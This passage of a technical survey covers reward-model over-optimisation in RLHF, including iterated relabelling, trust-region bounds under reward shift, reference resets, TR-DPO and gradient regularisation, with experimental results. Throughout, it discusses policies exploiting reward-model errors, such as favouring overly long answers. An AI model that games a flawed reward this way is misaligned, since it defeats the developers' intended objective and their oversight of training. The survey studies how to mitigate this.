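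DIAL was tested during reinforcement learning on 227 questions from XSTest, a set that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound harmful. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for 20 epochs of PPO. After each epoch, it wrote one answer per question, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these answers. Over three seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was also higher on held-out questions. The paper shows these results only as curves. The task has only two correct behaviours, complying or refusing, so it is much easier for a reward model than judging open-ended answers.

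Labels can matter a lot when the new answers differ greatly from the old ones. In another test, a reward model trained on fragments of student essays had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human scores on whole essays. DIAL raised this to 0.56, while training on labelled whole essays gave 0.86.

### Collecting new labels in rounds

The most direct correction is to have judges compare the current policy's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this procedure. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer. They then trained a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters and ran 6,000 steps of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy. They ran most set-ups with eight seeds. The reference penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, so it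 hardly restrained the policy.

The study varied three parts of the procedure:

- **Comparisons:** train on the latest round only, on all rounds together, or on a sample from all rounds that keeps the total constant.
- **Reward:** use the latest reward model, combine the scores of all the models so far, or average their weights.
- **Policy:** restart from the original fine-tuned model, continue from the latest policy, or start from a mixture of earlier policies.

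Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but some remained after four rounds in every set-up. For most methods, the gains became small after the third round. Training on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, but some of the advantage may come from having more data, since by the fourth round it used 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000.

The length example suggests another reason to keep old comparisons. A reward model fitted only to 300-word and 400-word answers scores shorter ones higher, so it pushes the policy back to 100 words. The next round's comparisons then favour longer answers, and the policy can swing back and forth. If both kinds of comparison count equally, the best fit is $w = 0$, and the reward model no longer pushes the policy either way. Weighting the data towards the current policy, as OCRM does, gives a better local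 fit but loses this protection against cycles.

Restarting the policy from the original model was the robust choice, although it limited how far optimisation could go. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so a better reward model doesn't automatically repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

### A trust region under a changing reward

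TRPO's theorem compares the new policy with the old one under a single reward. Suppose an update from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ to $\pi$ improves the average score under reward model $r$, and the developer then replaces $r$ with $r'$. If $J_r$ is the average score under $r$, the definitions give

$$J_{r'}(\pi) - J_{r'}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}) \ge \big[J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\big] - \omega\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{old}}),$$

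where $\omega$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of $r' - r$. Adding a constant to every score leaves $\omega$ at zero and undoes nothing. A change in how answers compare with one another can cancel the whole gain.

In the earlier retraining example, long and short answers scored 2.0 and 1.0 under the first reward model, and 0.4 and 1.2 under the retrained model. Suppose the policy had moved from 50% long answers to 90%. Its average score would have risen from 1.5 to 1.9 under the first model but fallen from 0.80 to 0.48 under the retrained model. The policy would therefore be worse under the retrained model even if every update had satisfied the theorem's conditions.

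The trust region also slows the recovery. If the policy can only choose between these two answers and each update is limited to 0.01 nats, raising the probability of one from 50% to 90% takes about seven updates, and reversing the change takes about seven more. A looser limit would let the policy respond faster to the corrected reward, but it would also have let the policy exploit the original one faster.

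### What a new reward model makes stale

In the same example, a value network trained on the first reward model predicts a score of 1.9. Under the second model, this gives long answers an advantage of −1.5 and short ones −0.7. The correct values are −0.08 and +0.72, so training would make short answers less likely when it should reinforce them. Because the error is the same for both kinds of answer, it cancels out of the plain policy gradient when averaged over many samples, but it still adds noise to every batch. PPO can also use value predictions from partway through an answer, and errors in those may not cancel.

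Ackermann and colleagues found that the value network's error stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 answers after a reset. They suspect this is why refitting the reward model every 10,000 answers worked much worse than refitting it every 100,000. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no value network.

Some programs normalise rewards by dividing each score by a running estimate of the scores' standard deviation. If a new reward model's scores are twice as spread out as the old one's, the policy's rewards are twice as large until the estimate adjusts. The reference penalty is then weaker relative to the reward, so the policy may drift further just when the reward has changed.

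**Optimiser averages.** Adam follows a running average of past gradients, which typically keeps 90% of its value at each update. If the new reward exactly reverses the gradient, the average takes seven updates to change direction, and until then the policy keeps moving the wrong way. Adam's average of squared gradients, which sets the step sizes, often keeps 99.9%, so the weight of old gradients takes about 700 updates to halve. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon also average past gradients and have the same problem.

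Resetting the value network and optimiser without changing the reward raised PPO's win rate by only 0.4 points in the OCRM ablation. That test doesn't measure how much a reset helps when the reward also changes.

The Fisher matrix stays valid when the reward model changes. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) gives the matrix's standard form for a language model, which contains the policy's log-probability gradients but no reward. K-FAC's two factors therefore become outdated only as the policy moves. The program can also keep the answers in the current batch and score them again with the new reward model.

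Mandal and colleagues also propose a version of the Fisher matrix that does depend on the reward. To prepare the policy for different prompts, they give more weight to the prompts in each batch where the policy scores worst, and they use the same weights in the matrix. A new reward model could change which prompts get more weight, so using one would mean recalculating the matrix.

TRPO scales each step to the same KL limit regardless of the reward, so a noisy new reward model can move the policy as far as an accurate one.

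### A bound on reward shift

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound on how far a policy's measured performance can be from its true performance. They measure performance as the reward, between 0 and 1, minus a reference penalty of strength $\beta$. The measurement uses $n$ prompts with $K$ answers each. It also clips the log-probability ratio in the penalty to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which is separate from PPO's clipping. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

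$$\underbrace{s\,\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big)(1+2\beta\tau)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{C\sqrt{L}}_{\text{reward shift}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,|\ell - \ell^{\tau}|}_{\text{clipping}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability ratio between the policy and the reference, $\ell^\tau$ is its clipped value, and $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. The factor $C = \sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ measures by chi-squared divergence how far the current prompts and answers have moved from that distribution.

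With 10,000 prompts, four answers per prompt, $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term is 0.044. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence is 3, then $C$ is 2 and the reward-shift term is 0.2. Adding prompts reduces the sampling term but not the reward-shift term.

The reward-shift term grows quickly with distance, because $C$ is at least $e^{D/2}$ at a KL divergence of $D$ nats. At 4.6 nats, $C$ is at least 10, so with a typical error of 0.1 the bound allows a total error of 1, the whole range of the reward. The policies in Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation experiments moved much further. Computing the bound also requires knowing the reward model's error against the true reward, and Tang and colleagues note that pairwise labels aren't normally enough to determine it.

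A low clipping threshold $\tau$ makes the measurement less noisy but distorts the penalty. Tang and colleagues show that the best threshold clips a fraction $2s\,(1+1/\sqrt K)$ of answers, which is 4.4% in this example. This fraction shrinks as the sample grows.

### Dividing a budget between prompts, answers and labels

If every answer takes the same compute to generate, one answer per prompt is best under the bound, because extra answers to the same prompt can't make up for having fewer prompts. If reading a new prompt takes $c$ times as much compute as writing one more answer, the best number of answers per prompt is $c^{2/3}$, or 1 if that is larger. For example, $c = 8$ gives four answers. This applies to measuring a policy's performance and doesn't carry over directly to training, because GRPO needs several answers per prompt to calculate advantages.

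Tang and colleagues give no formula for how many preference labels to collect, but labels can reduce the reward-shift term in two ways. More labels can lower $L$, and labels on answers closer to the current policy's can lower $C$. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, four times as many labels halve the term. Collecting the same number of labels where $C$ is half as large also halves it.

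Suppose $C$ is 10 and the typical error is 0.1. Quadrupling the number of labels of the old kind lowers the reward-shift term from 1 to 0.5. A reward model with the same typical error on the current policy's own answers would lower it to 0.1. When the reward model can't represent the true reward, more labels of the old kind can't reduce $L$ below a certain level, and only labeling fresh answers helps. So once the reward-shift term is larger than the sampling term, spending money on labels improves the bound more than spending it on additional prompts or answers.

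### Training the policy and reward model together

Some recent systems update the policy and the reward model continuously instead of in rounds. *Cooper* (2025) tunes both within the same training step. It trains the policy with GRPO and a KL penalty, and gives the reward model a reference answer to compare each response with.

*OASES* (2026) trains one model both to search for information and to evaluate how a search is progressing. As evaluator, the model answers the original question from the information found so far, and the program checks that answer against the known one. Because both roles share the same parameters and train on the same searches, the evaluator keeps up with the policy's changing behaviour. An update to one role also changes the other, so limiting the policy's step partly limits how much the evaluator changes.

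*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) alternates one policy update with a few updates to a network that predicts whether an answer will pass a check. Each update to this network uses new answers from the current policy and adjusts only the network's last part, which limits how fast the reward can change.

*OASES* and the flow-model method can get fresh labels automatically, because a program can check the answers against a known result. Human preferences can't be checked this way. Joint training without new labels would train the reward model on its own scores, which could reinforce its errors. A related method of creating labels automatically, which grouped the policy's answers by meaning and treated the most common meaning as preferred, did poorly in Ackermann and colleagues' tests. Its win rate on summaries with Pythia 1B was 57.1%, below PPO's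 62.9%, and varied widely between seeds.

These designs deal with reward error by updating the reward model more often. The size of the policy's step could also depend on that error, since smaller steps would give new labels time to arrive before the policy leaves the labeled region. The reward-shift bound suggests a limit on how far the policy can move. To keep $C$ at 2 or less, the policy must stay within 1.39 nats of the one that generated the responses in the latest comparisons. If every update uses 0.01 nats and moves the policy in the same direction, that allows eleven updates before the next round of labels.

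## Moving the reference policy and seeking flatter solutions

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and change how the policy trains against it. One technique moves the reference policy forward during training. Another steers the policy away from regions where small parameter changes alter the score abruptly. In their 2026 paper on gradient regularisation, Ackermann and colleagues argue that both techniques work by leading the policy to flatter regions, away from the sharp peaks that reward errors tend to form. In their experiments, the two techniques mostly did better than an ordinary reference penalty, but the theory rests on assumptions that text doesn't satisfy.

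### Reference resets and TR-DPO

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current policy, so the KL penalty starts again from zero. Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced resets in *ProRL* (2025) for long runs with verifiable rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that such runs stall after a few hundred steps because the KL divergence from a fixed reference grows until the penalty outweighs the reward.

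*Scaling Up RL* trained in eight stages and usually reset the reference policy when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When the first stage continued without a reset, the score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. However, each reset also cleared the optimiser's averages, and some coincided with new data or more answers per prompt. The penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so clearing the averages may have mattered as much as moving the reference.

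Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, had already applied the idea to DPO, which compares the policy with a reference inside its loss. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. The hard version copies the policy into the reference after a fixed number of steps. The soft version mixes the two sets of parameters after every step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

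With $\alpha = 0.6$, the original reference has a weight of 1% after five steps, so the reference follows closely behind the policy. A KL penalty with a reference that moves this fast acts much like a limit on each update. Resetting the reference before every batch would make the penalty measure distance from the old policy, as in the GRPO baseline of *Target Policy Optimization*.

DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, which shifts probability to text outside the training data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that the shape of the loss makes this hard to reverse. Part of the loss's curvature is proportional to $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, where $m$ measures how much further the policy favours the preferred answer than the reference does. This factor is 0.25 when $m = 0$ but only 0.0066 when $m = 5$. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns $m$ to zero and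 restores the curvature.

The results varied with the model and the version of TR-DPO. GPT-4 compared summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with TR-DPO and with DPO. It preferred the hard version of TR-DPO to DPO by 49.4% to 41.0%, but preferred DPO to the soft version by 47.8% to 40.0%. With 12 billion parameters, it narrowly preferred DPO to both versions. On AlpacaEval, a Llama 3 model had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.7% with the hard version and 18.2% with DPO, although the DPO figure came from another paper. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried several values of $\beta$ and found that at large KL divergences from the starting model, answers stayed better with a moving reference. They concluded that lowering $\beta$ alone doesn't achieve the same result.

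### Why resets should only loosen the penalty

That conclusion is surprising, because for a policy trained against a fixed reward model, the formula for the best policy under a reference penalty predicts the opposite. The calculation is the same as for repeated exact updates with REBEL. Each round that reaches its optimum multiplies every answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. After $i$ such rounds, the policy is

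$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{i\,r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/i)}.$$

So $i$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round with coefficient $\beta/i$. For example, five rounds with $\beta = 0.5$ lead to the same policy as one round with $\beta = 0.1$. With enough rounds, there is almost no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model.

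The derivation covers the optimum of each round but not the path that training takes, and a real run rarely reaches that optimum. If only the optimum mattered, a developer could choose a lower coefficient and skip the resets.

### The test on summaries

Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed reference with one reset every 200 steps. The task was summarizing forum posts, and an eight-billion-parameter gold model served as the true reward. They tuned the penalty separately for each method. For the smaller Pythia model, they tried coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets, so the penalty within each round between resets was several times stronger. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model scored above the dataset's reference summary.

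| Policy | Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. They made no difference for the larger Qwen model, which already did well with a fixed reference. TR-DPO changed DPO's results by less than two points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO has little to gain because it uses no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

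On the smaller Pythia model, no single coefficient with a fixed reference matched resetting the reference. In one comparison, a run with resets and $\beta = 0.3$ reached roughly the same learned reward after 1,200 steps as a run with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.06$, much as the formula predicts. But the run with resets had a significantly higher true reward.

A stricter test kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which gave this schedule the same theoretical optimum as the resets in every round. The schedule did better than a constant coefficient but worse than the resets. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round. If so, some of the benefit comes from where the penalty is centred, whether or not that region is flat.

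The earlier study of OCRM supports this finding. In its ablation, moving the penalty's starting point accounted for about two-thirds of the gain over PPO, even with the original reward model. That study used the same task and shared three authors with this one, so it isn't an independent replication. Resets also take many more gradient steps. Rounds of 400 steps gave better results than rounds of 200 but took too much computation for the main experiments.

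### From a small gradient to an accurate reward

To explain these results, Ackermann and colleagues connect the size of the policy gradient to the reward model's accuracy in three steps.

**A small gradient means a flat region of parameter space.** Between two parameter settings, the expected score changes by at most the distance between them times the largest Euclidean norm of the gradient on the straight line between them. The gradient is zero at the exact top of any peak, but sampling noise keeps the policy moving around the top, where a sharp peak has larger gradients than a flat one.

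**A flat region of parameter space means a flat region of answers.** This step adapts a result by Lee and Yoon (2025) for robots. It treats an answer as a point in a continuous space, and the policy as a mean answer plus Gaussian noise $Z$ of fixed spread. A small parameter change $v$ moves the mean answer by $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives. So if no parameter change below a certain size lowers the expected score by more than $\ell$, then no shift of the mean answer below some distance $D$ does either. If the slope of the score changes at a rate of at most $m$, the slope at the mean answer is at most

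$$G = \frac{\ell}{D} + \frac{m}{2} D + m\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

Suppose two sampled answers are within a distance $d$ of each other but their scores differ by more than $K$. At least one answer in such a sharp pair must lie further than $(K/d - G)/m$ from the mean. A flatter region has a smaller $\ell$, so this distance is larger and sharp pairs are rarer.

**Sharp pairs are reward errors.** If the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the true gap between two answers in a sharp pair is at most $Ld$. The reward model is then too confident about which one judges would prefer. Compared with the true reward, its Bradley-Terry loss is higher by at least

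$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(Ld)\big)^2\, P_{\mathrm{sharp}},$$

where $P_{\mathrm{sharp}}$ is the probability that two sampled answers form a sharp pair. With $K = 2$ and $Ld = 0.5$, the reward model gives one answer at least an 88% chance of winning, when the true chance is at most 62%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, they add at least 0.013 to the loss.

### Where the argument falls short

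By this argument, sharp peaks imply errors, but flat regions can contain errors too. In the earlier length example, the reward model added 0.98 for every extra 100 words, although judges disliked answers longer than 300 words. Ten more words raise the score by only about 0.1, so there is no sharp pair, yet the reward model scores the worse answer higher. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that seeking flatness could lead the policy to a flat but incorrect maximum. A developer watching the gradient norm would see nothing wrong at such a maximum. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe this problem in their experiments, but a steady preference for length is a common reward error.

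The second step also leaves the distance $D$ uncertain. The paper gives an upper limit for $D$ based on the direction in which the parameters move the answer most. But the guarantee has to hold in every direction, so $D$ depends on the direction in which the parameters move the answer least, and may be much smaller than that limit.

The assumptions fit text poorly because a language model chooses discrete tokens, so it has no mean answer to shift, and the distance between two answers has no obvious definition. "The result is 12" and "The result is 13" differ by one character, but only one can be correct. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for example in the model's internal representations, but they concede that the true reward for reasoning tasks may not be smooth under any such distance.

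The case therefore rests on measurements. In a run with resets, they estimated sharpness as the largest fall in score across 32 random changes to the parameters. They also used the gold model to label new pairs of answers and checked how well the reward model ranked them. The gradient norm spiked after each reset, and once the reward had levelled off, the norm, the sharpness and the reward model's loss all fell together. These quantities may share a cause without affecting each other. A better test varied the strength of an explicit penalty on the gradient. A stronger penalty lowered the reward model's loss, in some cases below its value before training, which neither resets nor a KL penalty did.

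### Penalising the gradient directly

Explicit gradient regularisation adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|g\|^2$ to the loss, where $g$ is the loss gradient and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The gradient of this penalty is $\gamma Hg$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. That matrix is far too large to store, so the program estimates the product $Hg$ from the difference between two gradients:

1. It samples a batch of answers and calculates $g$.
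2. It moves the parameters to $\theta + \varepsilon g$, a small step towards lower reward.
3. It calculates the gradient $g'$ there, using the same answers.
4. It restores the parameters and passes $g + \gamma\,(g'-g)/\varepsilon$ to the optimiser.

A policy with one parameter shows how this discourages sharp peaks. If $R'$ and $R''$ are the first and second derivatives of the expected score, the regularised gradient is $R'(1-\gamma R'')$. At the foot of a peak the slope steepens, so $R''$ is positive and regularisation shrinks the gradient. With $\gamma = 0.03$, the gradient shrinks by 60% when $R'' = 20$ and reverses when $R''$ exceeds about 33. A broad hill has a small $R''$, so the policy climbs it almost as fast as it would without regularisation.

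The extra gradient adds little time because generating answers takes up most of each batch. In the mathematics experiments, generation took 7.4 seconds per batch, while regularisation lengthened the policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, adding about 1% to the total. The method doesn't need a reference model, but it has to store a copy of the unperturbed parameters.

Ackermann and colleagues reused the original answers for $g'$, although in principle they should have sampled new ones, and perturbed only the model's transformer blocks. In single-seed tests on summaries with the smaller Pythia model, this version reached 58.4% at its best setting, compared with 53.0% with newly sampled answers and 53.6% with every parameter perturbed. All three scores are below the 62.2% that a fixed KL penalty achieved on the same task, and far below the 78.1% for resets. The tests may have used shorter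 runs, but they are not evidence that explicit regularisation can always replace resets.

### Results with reward models and judges

Gradient regularisation did better on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano labelled the comparisons for the reward model and also judged the final answers. The table gives win rates against the dataset's reference answers for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

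| Policy | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

At 3 billion parameters, Ackermann and colleagues tried only one value of $\gamma$ but two KL coefficients, so more tuning doesn't explain regularisation's lead. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they repeated the whole process three times, including training the reward model. Regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, while resets did best with the most accurate reward model. Resets did worse than a fixed KL penalty at two of the three model sizes, so their large gains on summaries don't extend to every task. All the runs used early stopping, so they don't show whether performance would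 have declined with further training.

The largest gains came with a language model as judge. On the grade-school mathematics problems, gradient regularisation reached 41.0% for the half-billion-parameter model and 67.8% for the larger one, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty. However, the KL runs used a single untuned coefficient, and a better one might narrow the gap. The smaller model reached the same accuracy using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with regularisation as it did using a 4-billion-parameter judge without it, and the two runs took 84 and 88 minutes respectively.

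Regularisation also helped when a rule calculated the reward, raising accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2% for the smaller model and from 72.9% to 75.7% for the larger. On the harder MATH dataset, accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000 without regularisation, but rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it.

### Other experiments on flatness

The closest outside test uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021. SAM moves the parameters a fixed distance in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it at the original point. Gradient regularisation does almost the same when $\gamma = \varepsilon$, because the combined gradient is then $g'$. Ackermann and colleagues set $\gamma = \varepsilon$ in their mathematics experiments.

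Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, added SAM to GRPO, DAPO and CISPO, using verifiable rewards and no reference penalty. Two of the three had also reported the result on flatness in robots. They applied SAM only to every fifth or tenth update, and measured how often the model solved a mathematics problem in a single attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 256 attempts. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, single-attempt accuracy was 15.6% without SAM and 15.2% with it, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%. The confidence intervals overlap, but the average share solved within 256 attempts was higher with SAM in all seven mathematics comparisons.

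Kim and colleagues explain SAM's effect in terms of the variety of solutions, not reward errors. They argue that ordinary training favours the correct solutions the model already writes often, and that SAM slows the growth of the gap between common and rare ones. In a test on code, SAM raised the success rate within 256 attempts from 85.6% to 89.6% but lowered it for a single attempt from 56.7% to 54.5%. These results confirm that seeking flatness takes little extra computation and is compatible with clipping. They don't reproduce the gains in single-attempt accuracy that Ackermann and colleagues found with rule-based rewards, and they don't test whether flatness protects against an inaccurate reward model.

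Evidence on reward hacking comes from image generation. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes hacking to sharp reward models and reports that using gradients from a flattened reward reduces it. The theory suits images better than text, because pixels can be changed by small amounts, which gives a natural measure of distance. For language models, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies SAM to DPO, which has no separate reward model. A short search in October 2026 found no independent replication of gradient regularisation with a learned reward for text, and no published criticism of the method.

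### Euclidean and Fisher norms

Gradient regularisation penalises the Euclidean norm $\sqrt{g^\top g}$, which, like an ordinary gradient step, depends on the parameters' units. The corresponding natural-gradient norm, $\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1} g}$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, does not depend on them. TRPO predicts that a step of $\delta$ nats will raise the score by $\sqrt{2\delta}$ times this norm. So when the Fisher norm is small, small changes in the policy's outputs can't alter the score much, which is closer to the theory's requirement.

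The theory's second step shows this directly. For a Gaussian policy with noise covariance $\Sigma$ and a single prompt, the Fisher matrix is $J^\top \Sigma^{-1} J$, so

$$v^\top F v = (Jv)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (Jv).$$

The Fisher length of a parameter change is thus the distance the mean answer moves, measured in units of the policy's noise. Flatness in the Fisher norm is flatness in the space of answers, so the uncertain conversion between the two is no longer needed. This follows from the definitions under the paper's assumptions, but it has the same limits for discrete text.

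The two norms can also respond differently as a policy becomes more confident. Suppose a policy writes "yes" with probability $p$, and "yes" scores one point more than "no". The Euclidean norm is $p(1-p)$ and the Fisher norm is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the Euclidean norm shrinks 25-fold and the Fisher norm fivefold. Both can therefore fall because the policy has become more certain, even if the reward model is wrong about "yes".

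The Fisher norm isn't necessarily a better penalty. If a policy could change each answer's probability freely, its squared Fisher norm would equal the variance of its answers' scores. Penalising the norm would then favour policies whose answers all score about the same, whether or not the scores are right.

Kim, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fisher SAM*, replaced SAM's Euclidean distance with the Fisher one and reported better results on several benchmarks. The formula for the perturbation, as *Monge SAM* (2025) gives it, is

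$$\Delta\theta = \rho\, \frac{F^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1} g}}.$$

With $\rho = \sqrt{2\delta}$, this is the TRPO step with the loss gradient in place of the reward gradient. TRPO takes the step to improve the policy, whereas Fisher SAM takes it to increase the loss, measures the gradient there and returns to the original parameters. Fisher SAM's neighbourhood is the same as the trust region in TRPO's quadratic approximation, so one estimate of $F$ could be used both to limit the update and to search for flat regions.

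The same search found no experiment that compared or combined the two norms in reinforcement learning of language models, but the search was too brief to rule one out. The existing results don't isolate the effect of the Euclidean norm either, because Ackermann and colleagues passed the regularised gradient to Adam, which rescales it separately for each parameter.
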